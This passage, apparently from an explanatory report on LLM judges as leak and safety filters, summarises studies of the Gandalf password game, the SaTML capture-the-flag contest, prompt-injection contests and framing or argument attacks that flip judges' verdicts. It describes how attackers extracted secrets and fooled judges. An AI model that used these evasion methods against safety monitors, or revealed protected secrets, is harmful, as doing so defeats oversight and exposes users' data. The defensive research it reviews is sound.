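|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.414 | 0.472 | 0.632 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| Judge (Claude Opus) | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.741 |

The ordinary F1 in the table weights all 11 types of data equally. The risk-weighted version counts a card or social security number nine times as much as a name or job title. The Opus judge found the most leaks overall, but it missed some of the most serious ones, and GLiNER2 scored higher on the weighted measure. With only six models in the test, the uncertainty ranges of those two weighted scores overlap.

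The averages hide large differences between the models under test. The Opus judge had a weighted F1 above 0.99 on text from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, but only 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1, where the pattern rules scored highest, at 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning hides the data by transforming it. That explanation fits poorly with their method, which counts only data that reappears word for word, apart from formatting. Response length may be a better explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the longest responses in a baseline test.

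The study excludes paraphrases and hints, so it tests judges on the leaks that pattern matching is best suited to catch. A strong judge still beat the pattern rules on average, but a shop that relied on the judge alone could miss a card number that a one-line rule would have caught.

### A judge with tools

Letting a judge run other checks itself can combine the strengths of matching and judging. Nakka, Wang and colleagues built such an auditor in *PrivacyEvalClaw* (October 2026), a language model with access to 33 tools, including guard models, detectors for personal data, and decoders for five kinds of encoding. It forms a first opinion about a reply, chooses tools to test that opinion, and investigates when their results conflict.

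The researchers first ran existing guards and judges on 125,000 responses to attempts to extract personal data, and found that the guards and judges often disagreed with one another. Some disagreements came from a lack of ability. In one example, a model answered a request for a person's taxpayer number with an encoded string. Several guards and judges concluded that the string contained the number, and one wrongly decoded it as 123456789. An ordinary decoder showed that the string encoded a harmless phrase. Those models were poor decoders, while the ordinary decoder supplied a correct R, as defined above, for that encoding.

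Other disagreements were about what counts as a leak. When a model replied with "[REDACTED]" in place of a loan number, three guards labeled the reply safe and three labeled it harmful. A rubric that covers redacted values would settle such a case, but a more capable judge might not.

Nakka and colleagues compared the auditor with human labels on 350 responses. They report agreement and Cohen's kappa for this comparison instead of recall and F1. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

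κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A majority vote of 12 guard models agreed with the human labels 50.7% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02. Always answering "disclosure" would have scored 62.3%, since people labelled 218 of the 350 responses as disclosures. The best plain judge, Qwen3-8B, reached 80.3% and a kappa of 0.60. The auditor reached 81.1% and 0.63 when it ran on Qwen3.5-27B, and 85.4% and 0.71 on the stronger Qwen3.6-Plus.

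It is hard to tell how much of this came from the tools. On Qwen3.5-27B, which is more than three times the size of Qwen3-8B, the auditor beat the best plain judge by less than one percentage point. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the auditor with versions that lacked some or all of the tools. It rated the full auditor's conclusions better than those of a judge without tools in 47% of cases and worse in 27%. But when the researchers removed only the guard models, it rated the reduced version's conclusions better than the full auditor's in 34% of cases and worse in 24%. The full auditor's clearest advantage was in documenting its evidence, which helps someone reviewing a verdict later.

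The human labels are also based on a different definition of a leak than the shop needs. The auditor's instructions count any specific-looking private detail about a named person as a disclosure, whether or not it is true. That rule suits an audit in which nobody knows the true values, but in the shop's case it would count an invented discount code as a leak.

The auditor processed about 114,000 tokens and cost 2.6 cents per response, compared with 2,300 tokens and 0.18 cents for a plain judge on the same model. For the shop's 100,000 monthly replies, the auditor would cost about $2,600 and the plain judge about $180. It would be more practical to audit a sample, or to investigate replies on which cheaper checks disagree. Nakka and colleagues note that an unfamiliar cipher can still defeat the auditor if none of its decoders fits, because the auditor then has to rely on the language model's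 own reading.

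## How did judges do when thousands of people tried to extract a secret?

Most of the leak detectors described so far ran on stored or generated text, where nobody could read a refusal and try again. Two public experiments tested defences against people who could retry. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, teams wrote defences to protect a secret and then attacked one another's. Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than today's, so their success rates are not reliable estimates for current systems.

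### The original game

In May 2023 Lakera released Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. More than 200,000 people played it in roughly the first three weeks. *You shall not pass* (Mathys, 2023) describes its seven levels, each with a different defence. On the fourth, a second GPT model read the player's message and the chatbot's reply and decided whether the chatbot had revealed the password. This was one of the hardest levels, because the second model could recognise many disclosures that a text search missed. Players who beat it mostly got the chatbot to give partial information, or to describe the password while claiming not to reveal it. The second model read only one exchange at a time, so it could not combine what several replies disclosed.

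On the sixth level, the second model saw only the player's message and judged whether it asked about the password. That level was easier than Lakera expected, since players could often get past it by referring to the password indirectly. The seventh level combined model checks on the message and the exchange with simple word filters. According to Lakera, 8% of players reached that level.

It is hard to tell from these results how much each defence contributed, because everyone faced the levels in the same order and only people who had beaten the earlier levels reached the later ones.

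### The randomised trial

To separate the effects, Lakera ran a modified game as an experiment from 1 October to 7 November 2024. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that it collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The software randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4). It also assigned the chatbot one of three jobs: a general assistant, a tool that summarised whatever the player submitted, or a specialist that discussed only wizards, which stood in for a narrow application such as customer support.

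Players began with an undefended chatbot, then faced one with a brief instruction to protect the password. Those who beat both faced three stronger defences in random order. One was a word check, which in the general setting blocked any reply containing the password and any message containing "password" or "secret". Another was the LLM checker. The third was a strong prompt, which gave the chatbot long instructions with examples of what to refuse. A final level combined all three.

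The LLM checker was a second call to the same model that had written the reply. It received the password, the player's message and the reply. In the general setting, it had to explain in one sentence whether a reader could work out the password from the reply, then answer Yes or No. The software blocked the reply if the letters "yes" appeared anywhere in the checker's output, so an explanation containing "yesterday" would also have blocked it. In the summarising setting, the checker could also reject a reply for not being a summary. The wizard setting used another call to check that the chatbot had stayed on its subject.

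Pfister and colleagues measure security with the attacker failure rate. They count one player's attempts at one level as a session, and calculate:

attacker failure rate = sessions that end without the password / all attacker sessions

These were the rates in the general setting:

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Brief instruction | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
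| Word check | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LLM checker | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Strong prompt | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| All three combined | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

About a tenth of players failed even when there was no defence. They presumably lost interest or didn't understand the game, but the measure counts them the same as players stopped by a defence. Some players must also have failed the harder levels because they got bored. A criminal who wanted the password would probably have persisted longer.

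With GPT-3.5, players failed less often against the LLM checker than against the brief instruction alone, even though the checker level included that instruction. Everyone who faced the checker had already beaten the brief instruction, so they were a more skilled or more persistent group. Their lower failure rate therefore doesn't mean that the checker made the chatbot less secure.

Pfister and colleagues call the checker "unexpectedly weak" and suggest two reasons. The checker and the chatbot were the same model, so the same attacks could work on both. The checker's instructions also contained examples of disguised disclosures, which helped against attacks closely resembling them but helped less than expected against new kinds. In the summarising setting, the checker level had attacker failure rates of 0.88 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 with GPT-4. Much of that resistance came from the setting,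 because the few examples and the one-line instruction on the preceding level had already produced rates of 0.81 and 0.53.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the defences. Pfister and colleagues warn that they put more work into the strong prompt than into the LLM checker, and that their results do not support general conclusions about which type is more secure. A software error also put a wrong password alongside the real one in the strong prompt for the general setting during the first three weeks. The false password could have helped the defence by misleading players, and some of the best teams at SaTML planted them deliberately. Pfister and colleagues did not measure the error's effect, but they believe it was small.

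### How secure was the combined level?

Of the players who reached the combined level, 2.9% beat it in the general setting, 6.3% in the summarising setting and 6.4% in the wizard setting. These rates may understate how often players who tried the level beat it, because they seem to include people who never tried. In the general setting, 24.4% of all players solved the three preceding levels and 0.7% solved the last one, and 0.7% divided by 24.4% is 2.9%.

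The failure rates for actual sessions are lower. In the summarising setting they ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 across the three models, so players got the password in 17% to 42% of sessions at the combined level. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many players qualified for the level and then stopped. The combination kept the password from every player only in the general assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, and few players got far enough to test it.

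To find out whether the three defences stopped the same attacks, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session at those levels in the general and wizard settings. They discarded the prompts that the brief instruction could stop and submitted the rest to each defence separately. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three defences. Since the defences missed different attacks, an operator could stop many more by using them together.

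An attack that the experiment counted as unblocked did not necessarily reveal the password. Software recognised the chatbot's own refusals by their wording, so it could count an evasive answer that gave nothing away as unblocked. When Pfister and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-4o, more attacks went unblocked than with the older models, partly because many of its replies withheld the password without using a standard refusal.

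### Weighing security against usability

A defence that blocks every message is perfectly secure and useless. Pfister and colleagues therefore pair the attacker failure rate with a second measure, the session completion rate:

session completion rate = honest sessions with no blocked message / all honest sessions

If every session contains one message, this equals one minus the false positive rate. Gandalf has no honest users, so the researchers used two other sets of prompts. One had 1,000 ordinary requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The other had 60 harmless requests that they wrote to look suspicious, such as a question about how to protect a password.

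The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the test set. With GPT-4, the LLM checker wrongly blocked 0.5% of the ordinary requests and 3.5% of the suspicious-looking ones. The 3.5% represents only two requests, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. A bank's support desk, where customers often ask about passwords, would probably see more false alarms than a general chatbot.

An operator can combine the two measures into one score:

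V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usability

The weight λ runs from 0, when only security matters, to 1, when only usability does. Suppose the shop has all three defences and has to decide when to block a reply. It could block whenever any one of them objects. In the trial data, this rule stopped 84% of the resubmitted attacks but let through only 62% of the suspicious-looking honest requests. Or it could block only when all three object. That rule let through 99% of the honest requests but stopped just 10% of the attacks. (The 10% comes from the paper's table of scores, and is somewhat lower than the 14.5% reported elsewhere in the paper for the same overlap.)

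If the shop gives security and usability equal weight, so that λ is 0.5, the scores are:

- block if any defence objects: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.73
- block only if all three object: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.545

Blocking on any objection scores higher. But if usability matters three times as much as security, λ is 0.75, and the strict rule scores 0.675 while the lenient rule scores about 0.77. The shop can do better than either by treating the defences differently. At equal weights, the best rule scored 0.76. It blocked a reply whenever the checker or the strong prompt objected, but not when only the word check did. Ignoring a lone objection from the word check makes sense because many harmless messages contain the word "password".

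The completion rate doesn't measure all of a defence's side effects. With the strong prompt, GPT-4 refused no ordinary questions, but its replies were typically about 85% as long as the undefended model's, and their content changed too. A separate judge doesn't change the replies it lets through.

### Closing a session after several blocks

Players who eventually succeeded had usually failed several times first, and a defender can treat those failures as a warning. Pfister and colleagues took successful sessions in which the last prompt had got past all three defences, ran every earlier prompt through the same defences, and counted the blocks. If the software had closed each session after the third block, it would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

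Honest users also trigger blocks, so they can lose their sessions too. If a user sends L messages and the defence wrongly blocks each with probability p, the chance that the session stays open under a limit of T blocks is:

P(open) = Σ C(L, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

Here C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of L. Suppose a customer sends the shop ten messages, and the defence wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages. If one block ended the session, the customer would finish 60% of the time. If the session ended only at the third block, the customer would finish almost 99% of the time. But if all ten messages resembled the suspicious-looking test requests, of which the strict combination blocked 38%, the customer would finish only about 20% of the time, even with the limit of three.

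The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, as Pfister and colleagues assumed when they constructed their honest sessions. In practice, the same people would tend to trigger them repeatedly, such as an employee with a long question about a staff discount that isn't working. The 75% figure also comes from a simulation based on people who didn't know about the limit. Someone who knew about it could send fewer careless attempts or open a new account after each closure, so the benefit depends on how well the operator can recognise a returning user.

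### The SaTML competition

Lakera wrote all of Gandalf's defences, but in the SaTML competition the participants wrote them, and there were prizes for the defences that the fewest teams could break. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. The secret was a random six-character string of letters and digits in the instructions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B.

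Each defence could have up to three parts: extra instructions for the chatbot, a short program that edited its replies, and an LLM filter. The filter was another model call that could see the secret, the user's last message and the draft reply, and could rewrite or block the reply. The organisers tested each defence on ordinary questions to check that the chatbot was still useful, and accepted 44 of the 72 submissions. Attackers could then practise on copies with random secrets before trying for the real ones, when they lost points for each additional conversation.

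The attackers held 137,063 chats, and 5,461 (4%) ended with the correct secret. Of the 65 attacking teams, 35 extracted at least one secret. All 44 defences failed at least once.

A 4% success rate per chat is therefore compatible with every defence being broken at least once. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 17 chats. Real chats are not independent, and some defences were much stronger than others, but the teams held more than 3,000 chats per defence on average. Longer chats also succeeded more often. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats, compared with about 6% of the failed ones.

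The three winning defences made little use of the LLM filter. All three planted decoys, which are false secrets meant to mislead attackers, and used the program to search replies for the real secret and simple variations of it.

- Team Hestia used its LLM filter only to restore capital letters that its program had changed. When the team gave the filter more complex instructions, it often made unwanted edits.
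- Team RSLLM used the filter to repair capitals and to refuse replies that revealed the secret in forms its program missed. The team did not rely heavily on those refusals because an attacker who adapted to the filter could get past it.
- Team WreckTheLine had no LLM filter.

The rules partly explain this. They limited the filter's instructions to 512 characters, or little more than a hundred tokens, which is far shorter than the rubrics OpenAI recommends for its own judge. The filter also had to preserve the chatbot's ordinary answers, and the models of the time were unreliable at editing text. Llama-2, for example, could not dependably restore capital letters. The competition therefore provides little evidence about how well a guard model would do if it had a full rubric and returned only a verdict.

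A more capable chatbot was not always easier to protect. Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 followed instructions better. Team Hestia observed that Llama-2 revealed the secret more readily, but usually in a form so close to the original that a program could detect it. GPT-3.5 revealed the secret less readily, but when it did, it could follow complicated requests to disguise it.

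Some attackers also used the defences to check their answers. If a filter reacted only to the true secret, they could tell from its reaction that they had found it, without using up a scored guess. A judge that knows the secret could expose the shop to the same risk. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that attackers will probably evade filters, even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect. They consider decoys more promising, although attackers in this competition learned to recognise the fixed ones.

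### From a password game to a deployed system

A password makes a good test because a player either enters the right word or doesn't, and nobody needs a second model to grade the result. Players also adapt to what they see, while stored test sets are fixed. The games are convincing evidence that a defence can stop most attempts and still fail against a persistent group of people.

The games are much less informative about how often a deployed system would leak. Everyone in them was an attacker and lost a few points at most for failing. The shop's customers are mostly honest, and its few attackers may give up sooner than someone competing for a prize, or work much harder if the secret is valuable. A short password is also unusually easy to define and search for. Debenedetti and colleagues expect information with no fixed wording, such as another client's data, to be harder to protect.

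An LLM judge did better in a later contest than Gandalf's LLM checker had. From December 2024 to April 2025, 839 participants tried to hijack an email assistant by sending it messages with hidden instructions. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that an LLM judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, compared with 60% to 68% for text classifiers, and that attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. That judge looked for instructions in incoming emails, which is a different task from recognising a disguised secret in a reply.

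Chatbots still leak secrets, as a capture-the-flag study from November, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), found. Some leaks happen without anyone asking for the secret. Gandalf's chatbots occasionally revealed the password when answering the harmless test questions, in some cases because they used it as an ordinary word.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested for a subtler kind of leak. The researchers told eight leading models to protect a number, asked them unrelated questions, and tried to reconstruct the number from the answers. A few models resisted, including GPT-5.4 nano, but the researchers used what they learned to recover full Social Security numbers from a realistic software agent. A judge reading the answers one at a time might have found nothing to block.

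## Can a judge be persuaded that harmful content is harmless?

A judge can miss a violation because it doesn't recognise the content, or because the surrounding text leads it to treat the content as acceptable. The success rates from Gandalf and the SaTML competition combine both failures. To study persuasion separately from disguise, researchers keep the harmful content unchanged and visible, and vary only the text around it. In the shop example, a draft that contains the discount code leaks it with or without an apology at the start, so the apology should not change the verdict.

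### Flip rate and noise floor

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, turned this idea into a measurement. They showed a judge the same reply twice, once as it was and once with a fixed piece of text, or framing, added before or after it. They then calculated:

flip rate = correct verdicts that change when the framing is added / all correct verdicts on the original replies

Replies that the judge got wrong at the start don't count, so every flip is a new error.

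Some verdicts would change even without any framing. Researchers usually set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but this doesn't make it fully consistent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when they repeated a run at temperature zero. They attribute this partly to the servers, which process requests in batches and calculate slightly differently depending on the batch. These small differences can change a verdict when the judge finds two answers almost equally likely.

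To measure this inconsistency, Zhou and colleagues gave each judge the original replies three times. A judge's noise floor is the share of replies that did not get the same verdict all three times. If a flip rate is no higher than the noise floor, the framing may have had no effect.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 291 of 300 harmful replies as unsafe. The researchers then added a framing that began with a short refusal, and left the harmful text after it unchanged. The judge changed 58 of its 291 correct verdicts to "safe", a flip rate of 19.9% against a noise floor of 0.5%. It also changed its verdict to "unsafe" on two of the nine replies it had originally missed. The number of missed replies therefore rose from 9 to 65 (9 + 58 − 2), and the false negative rate from 3.0% to 21.7%.

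Because the replies come in pairs, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which uses only the verdicts that changed and measures whether they moved mostly in one direction. Of the 60 that changed, 58 moved towards "safe", a split that would almost never happen if both directions were equally likely. However, nearly all the verdicts started as "unsafe", so even random errors would mostly have moved them towards "safe". Zhou and colleagues therefore ran another test, comparing the flips with how often the judge disagreed with itself on the same replies. Again, there were far too many flips to be explained by chance.

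The framing also made the judge less consistent. When GPT-4o-mini judged each framed reply three times, its verdicts differed on 10.0% of them. Taking the majority of the three verdicts lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so an operator could not solve the problem by asking the same judge again.

### Nine framings and eight judges

Zhou and colleagues took their 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers from older chatbots. Half were harmful answers and half were refusals. Six framings made the harmful answers sound responsible, and three made the refusals sound dangerous. A byte-by-byte check confirmed that all 2,700 framed versions contained the original text unchanged.

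Seven of the eight judges were language models that read the harmful request along with the reply, and the eighth was a keyword filter. GPT-4o-mini appeared twice, with a longer and a shorter rubric. The table gives the language models' flip rates on harmful replies, in percent.

| Judge | Refusal before the content | Claimed educational setting | Ethical reflection | Disclaimer | Imitation of safety reasoning | Moralising close | *Noise floor* |
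|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, longer rubric | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shorter rubric | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
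| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Most framings had little effect on most judges, but two judges had serious weaknesses, each to a different framing. The refusal flipped a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, which is below that model's noise floor. A claimed educational setting flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. An operator who tested a judge with just one of these framings could easily have missed its main weakness.

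The two guard models gave very different results. None of the nine framings flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is within its noise floor. Llama Guard 4's errors were highly repeatable. The claimed educational setting flipped 11.9% of its correct verdicts on all three readings. The researchers could not repeat Llama Guard 4's readings of the original replies, so they estimated its noise floor from framed ones. DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor is higher than all its flip rates, so the experiment can't show whether framing affects it.

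The flips were concentrated in certain subjects. With the refusal in front, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 46% of the disinformation replies and 44% of the sexual ones, but on none of the 17 about malware and hacking. With the claimed educational setting, Llama Guard 4 flipped on 35% of the privacy replies and on none of the 15 about malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose but not into code. The groups are small, but customer-service replies are also prose, so the malware results should not reassure the shop.

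Framing rarely made the language models wrongly flag a refusal, and the highest flip rate for any of them was 2.3%. The keyword filter had passed 287 of the refusals, but it flagged all 287 after the researchers added one sentence suggesting that the chatbot was complying.

Two people reviewed a sample that included 100 of the flipped verdicts to check whether they were errors, and confirmed that 90 were. In the other ten, the benchmark had wrongly labelled a reply containing harmful material as a refusal, so the judge was right to change its verdict. One reviewer was an author of the study, and the other, who was independent, saw only 40 of the 145 items in the full sample.

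These rates apply to nine handwritten framings and mostly small or mid-priced judges. The replies came from chatbots two generations old, and a length limit cut off about 60% of the replies mid-sentence. A determined attacker could probably find more effective wording, while a stronger judge might resist all nine framings.

### Tone and claims

When an added sentence refuses a request or says the material is for a course, a judge that changes its verdict may not be making a mistake about style. The sentence adds a claim, and a reader could reasonably think the claim changes what the whole message means. Disclaimers, ethical reflections and moralising add only tone, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

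Zhou and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately, each combining results for harmful replies and refusals. Framings that added only tone flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini with the longer rubric and 1.7% of those by Llama Guard 4. Framings that added a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%, respectively. Each group flipped less than 0.5% of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

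The evidence that tone alone can mislead a judge is weaker than the evidence that claims can. The most effective tone-only framing, the ethical reflection, changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and five from "safe" to "unsafe". That is more change than the judge's inconsistency would explain, but the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant after correction for testing nine framings.

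Operators also need to treat tone and claims differently, because a safety judge can always ignore tone, but some rubrics make claims relevant. A medical service might give doctors dosage information that it withholds from the public, so its judge has to consider who is asking. Checking the user's login would be safer than relying on the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a doctor. The shop's chatbot, however, should never reveal the discount code, so its rubric can state that no claim about the reader or the purpose changes the verdict.

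Some framings made judges stricter. The disclaimer and the imitation of safety reasoning each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies that it had otherwise missed, and neither caused it to miss any new ones. The moralising close led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 that it had otherwise missed. A likely reason is that a warning about dangerous content also signals that such content is present. The flip rate is 0.0% in all three cases because it counts only correct verdicts that become incorrect. Studies of framing should also report improvements.

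### The effect of a shorter rubric

GPT-4o-mini had a 19.9% flip rate even though its rubric included instructions to assess content instead of tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. The shorter rubric's instructions were to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to consider only whether the reply contained specific, usable harmful content. With that rubric, the same model's flip rate for the same framing fell to 1.7%, or five replies.

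The shorter rubric may have made the judge slightly more likely to flag a refusal that ends with a lecturing sentence. Adding such a sentence made the judge flag 2.3% of the refusals it had previously passed under the shorter rubric, compared with 0.4% under the longer one. This difference is small enough to be chance.

Since the model and the replies were the same, the improvement must have come from the rubric. But the two rubrics differed in length, wording and how narrow a question they asked, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. Both also required the judge to label the reply as a refusal or not before labeling it as safe or unsafe. That order may have given a superficial refusal more influence than it would have in a filter that asks a single question.

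*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the description of the judge's role, without changing its meaning, made the same model stricter or more lenient. Operators who shorten a rubric should therefore test the new version on their own content. The shop can easily write a narrow rubric that blocks any reply from which a reader could recover the code, whatever else the reply contains.

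### Rewriting a reply in another style

A whole reply can also be rewritten in a different style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the original ones for 99% to 100% of the replies. The rewriting therefore barely changed which replies people judged harmful.

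Four guard models judged both versions. These were their false negative rates on the originals and the stories:

| Guard model | Original replies | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose by 0.24, which means it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful replies. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter with stories, and its false positive rate rose from 0.12 to 0.18. The news style raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate by 0.12 but had little effect on the other judges. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four.

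Rewriting is a less strict test of persuasion than adding a sentence, because it may have made some instructions vaguer or harder to find without changing whether people considered the reply harmful. The test also had only 50 harmful replies, so each one accounts for 0.02 of the false negative rate. But no one had designed these styles to deceive a judge, and a user might ask a chatbot for a story for ordinary reasons. Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, which added text aimed at the judge to the output, and some of these made WildGuard classify every harmful reply as safe.

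### Persuading a mathematics grader

The most systematic study of rhetoric comes from mathematics. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, wanted a task in which persuasion should be irrelevant. They collected questions from six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and asked 14 language models to score the solutions from 0 to 5. They then added sentences that used one of seven techniques:

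- consistency: an appeal to the grader's supposed earlier judgments
- majority: a claim that most people agree
- flattery: praise for the grader
- reciprocity: a request for fair treatment in return for effort
- pity: a mention of hardship
- authority: a claim that an expert approves
- identity: an appeal to the grader's role or values

The techniques raised a grader's average score on a benchmark by up to 8%. In that case, GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the solutions appealed to consistency. Most increases were much smaller. Counting only the cases in which scores rose, the average increase across the four graders that the paper reports in most detail ranged from 0.89% for appeals to pity to 3.55% for appeals to consistency.

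Some techniques were more reliable than others. Each was tested with four graders on six benchmarks, so it had 24 chances to raise an average score. Reciprocity succeeded in 23, consistency in 22, majority in 11 and pity in 7. Hwang and colleagues count any increase as a success, even one of 0.1%, so random variation alone would produce about 12 successes. There is therefore no evidence that majority or pity helped overall.

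Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the graders were vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o are mixed. It gave the persuasive versions lower average scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by as much as 6.5%, although reciprocity raised them on five.

The techniques succeeded more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion-parameter version, so larger models were not reliably safer. Using two techniques together had a larger effect than using one. On one benchmark, combining consistency and identity raised the average score given by Qwen 2.5 14B by 10.6%, while the most effective single technique raised it by 3.4%.

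The researchers also tried telling the grader to ignore persuasion, which reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking the grader to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language entered its reasoning. They tested both remedies on only one model and one benchmark, where no single technique had raised the average by more than 1.8%, so this is weak evidence that warnings fail in general, though it is consistent with the failure of the warning in GPT-4o-mini's longer rubric.

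Results from mathematics are only indirect evidence about safety verdicts. A math grader can give partial credit, so a persuasive sentence may add a few tenths of a point without turning a fail into a pass. The grader also has to find calculation errors and may rely on other cues when it is uncertain, whereas harmful instructions are often obvious. These differences suggest that safety judges might be harder to persuade. However, an expert's approval has no bearing on whether a calculation is correct, but context can sometimes make sensitive information acceptable. Claims about context or approval are therefore more relevant to a safety verdict, which could make safety judges easier to persuade.

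### Challenging a verdict

In all of these experiments, the judge saw the persuasive text when it first read the content. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (June 2026), Dutta and Moharir instead let the judge reach a verdict and then argued with it. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question without arguing, the judges changed only two of 200 verdicts, and they changed none when neutrally asked to reconsider.

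The researchers then challenged each verdict by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving reasons for a particular answer. When the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts changed. Citing experts changed the most verdicts, at 74%. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the changes moved away from the answer people preferred.

In another run, the researchers chose which answer to favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported it. This time 19.4% of the verdicts changed. Dutta and Moharir summarise both results with an Evaluation Robustness Score:

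ERS = 1 − (0.5 × PS + 0.5 × DS)

Persuasion susceptibility (PS) is the share of verdicts that change. Directional steering (DS) is how much more often the judge picks the favoured answer after a challenge than after a neutral request to reconsider, or zero if the difference is negative. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1.

When every challenge opposed the verdict, each change was also a move towards the favoured answer. PS and DS were therefore both 0.49:

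ERS = 1 − (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.49) = 0.51

In the other run, PS was 0.194, and the judges picked the favoured answer slightly less often than after the neutral request, so DS was zero:

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × 0.194 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.903

Almost one verdict in five changed, so the higher score is less reassuring than it looks. The first run is closer to what a safety filter would face, because a person trying to get a blocked reply released would always argue against the verdict.

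The size of the effect is also uncertain. The published figures for the second run imply that challenges changed about 18% of verdicts when they opposed the judge and about 21% when they agreed with it. In that run, being questioned at all seems to have mattered more than which answer the challenger preferred. The 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% from the first run. Both runs measured preferences between ordinary answers, using two models from the same family.

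*Jagged Judges* (2026), an August study from Meta, tested similar challenges on the safety verdicts of nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating a question, adding irrelevant characters or reordering arguments changed 2% to 9% of a model's verdicts, depending on the model. On a representative sample of 100 chatbot replies, scripted challenges over ten turns changed 12% to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts on average. When three language models wrote new arguments in response to the judge, at least one of them changed the verdict in 70% of cases.

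Across the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted challenges were away from the correct label, as were 70% of those when a language model wrote the arguments. When the judges had to answer yes or no, more of the changes were towards the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", than towards the more permissive one. The challenger always argued against the judge's current verdict, so it often argued that acceptable content was harmful, whereas someone trying to get blocked content released would argue only that it was harmless.

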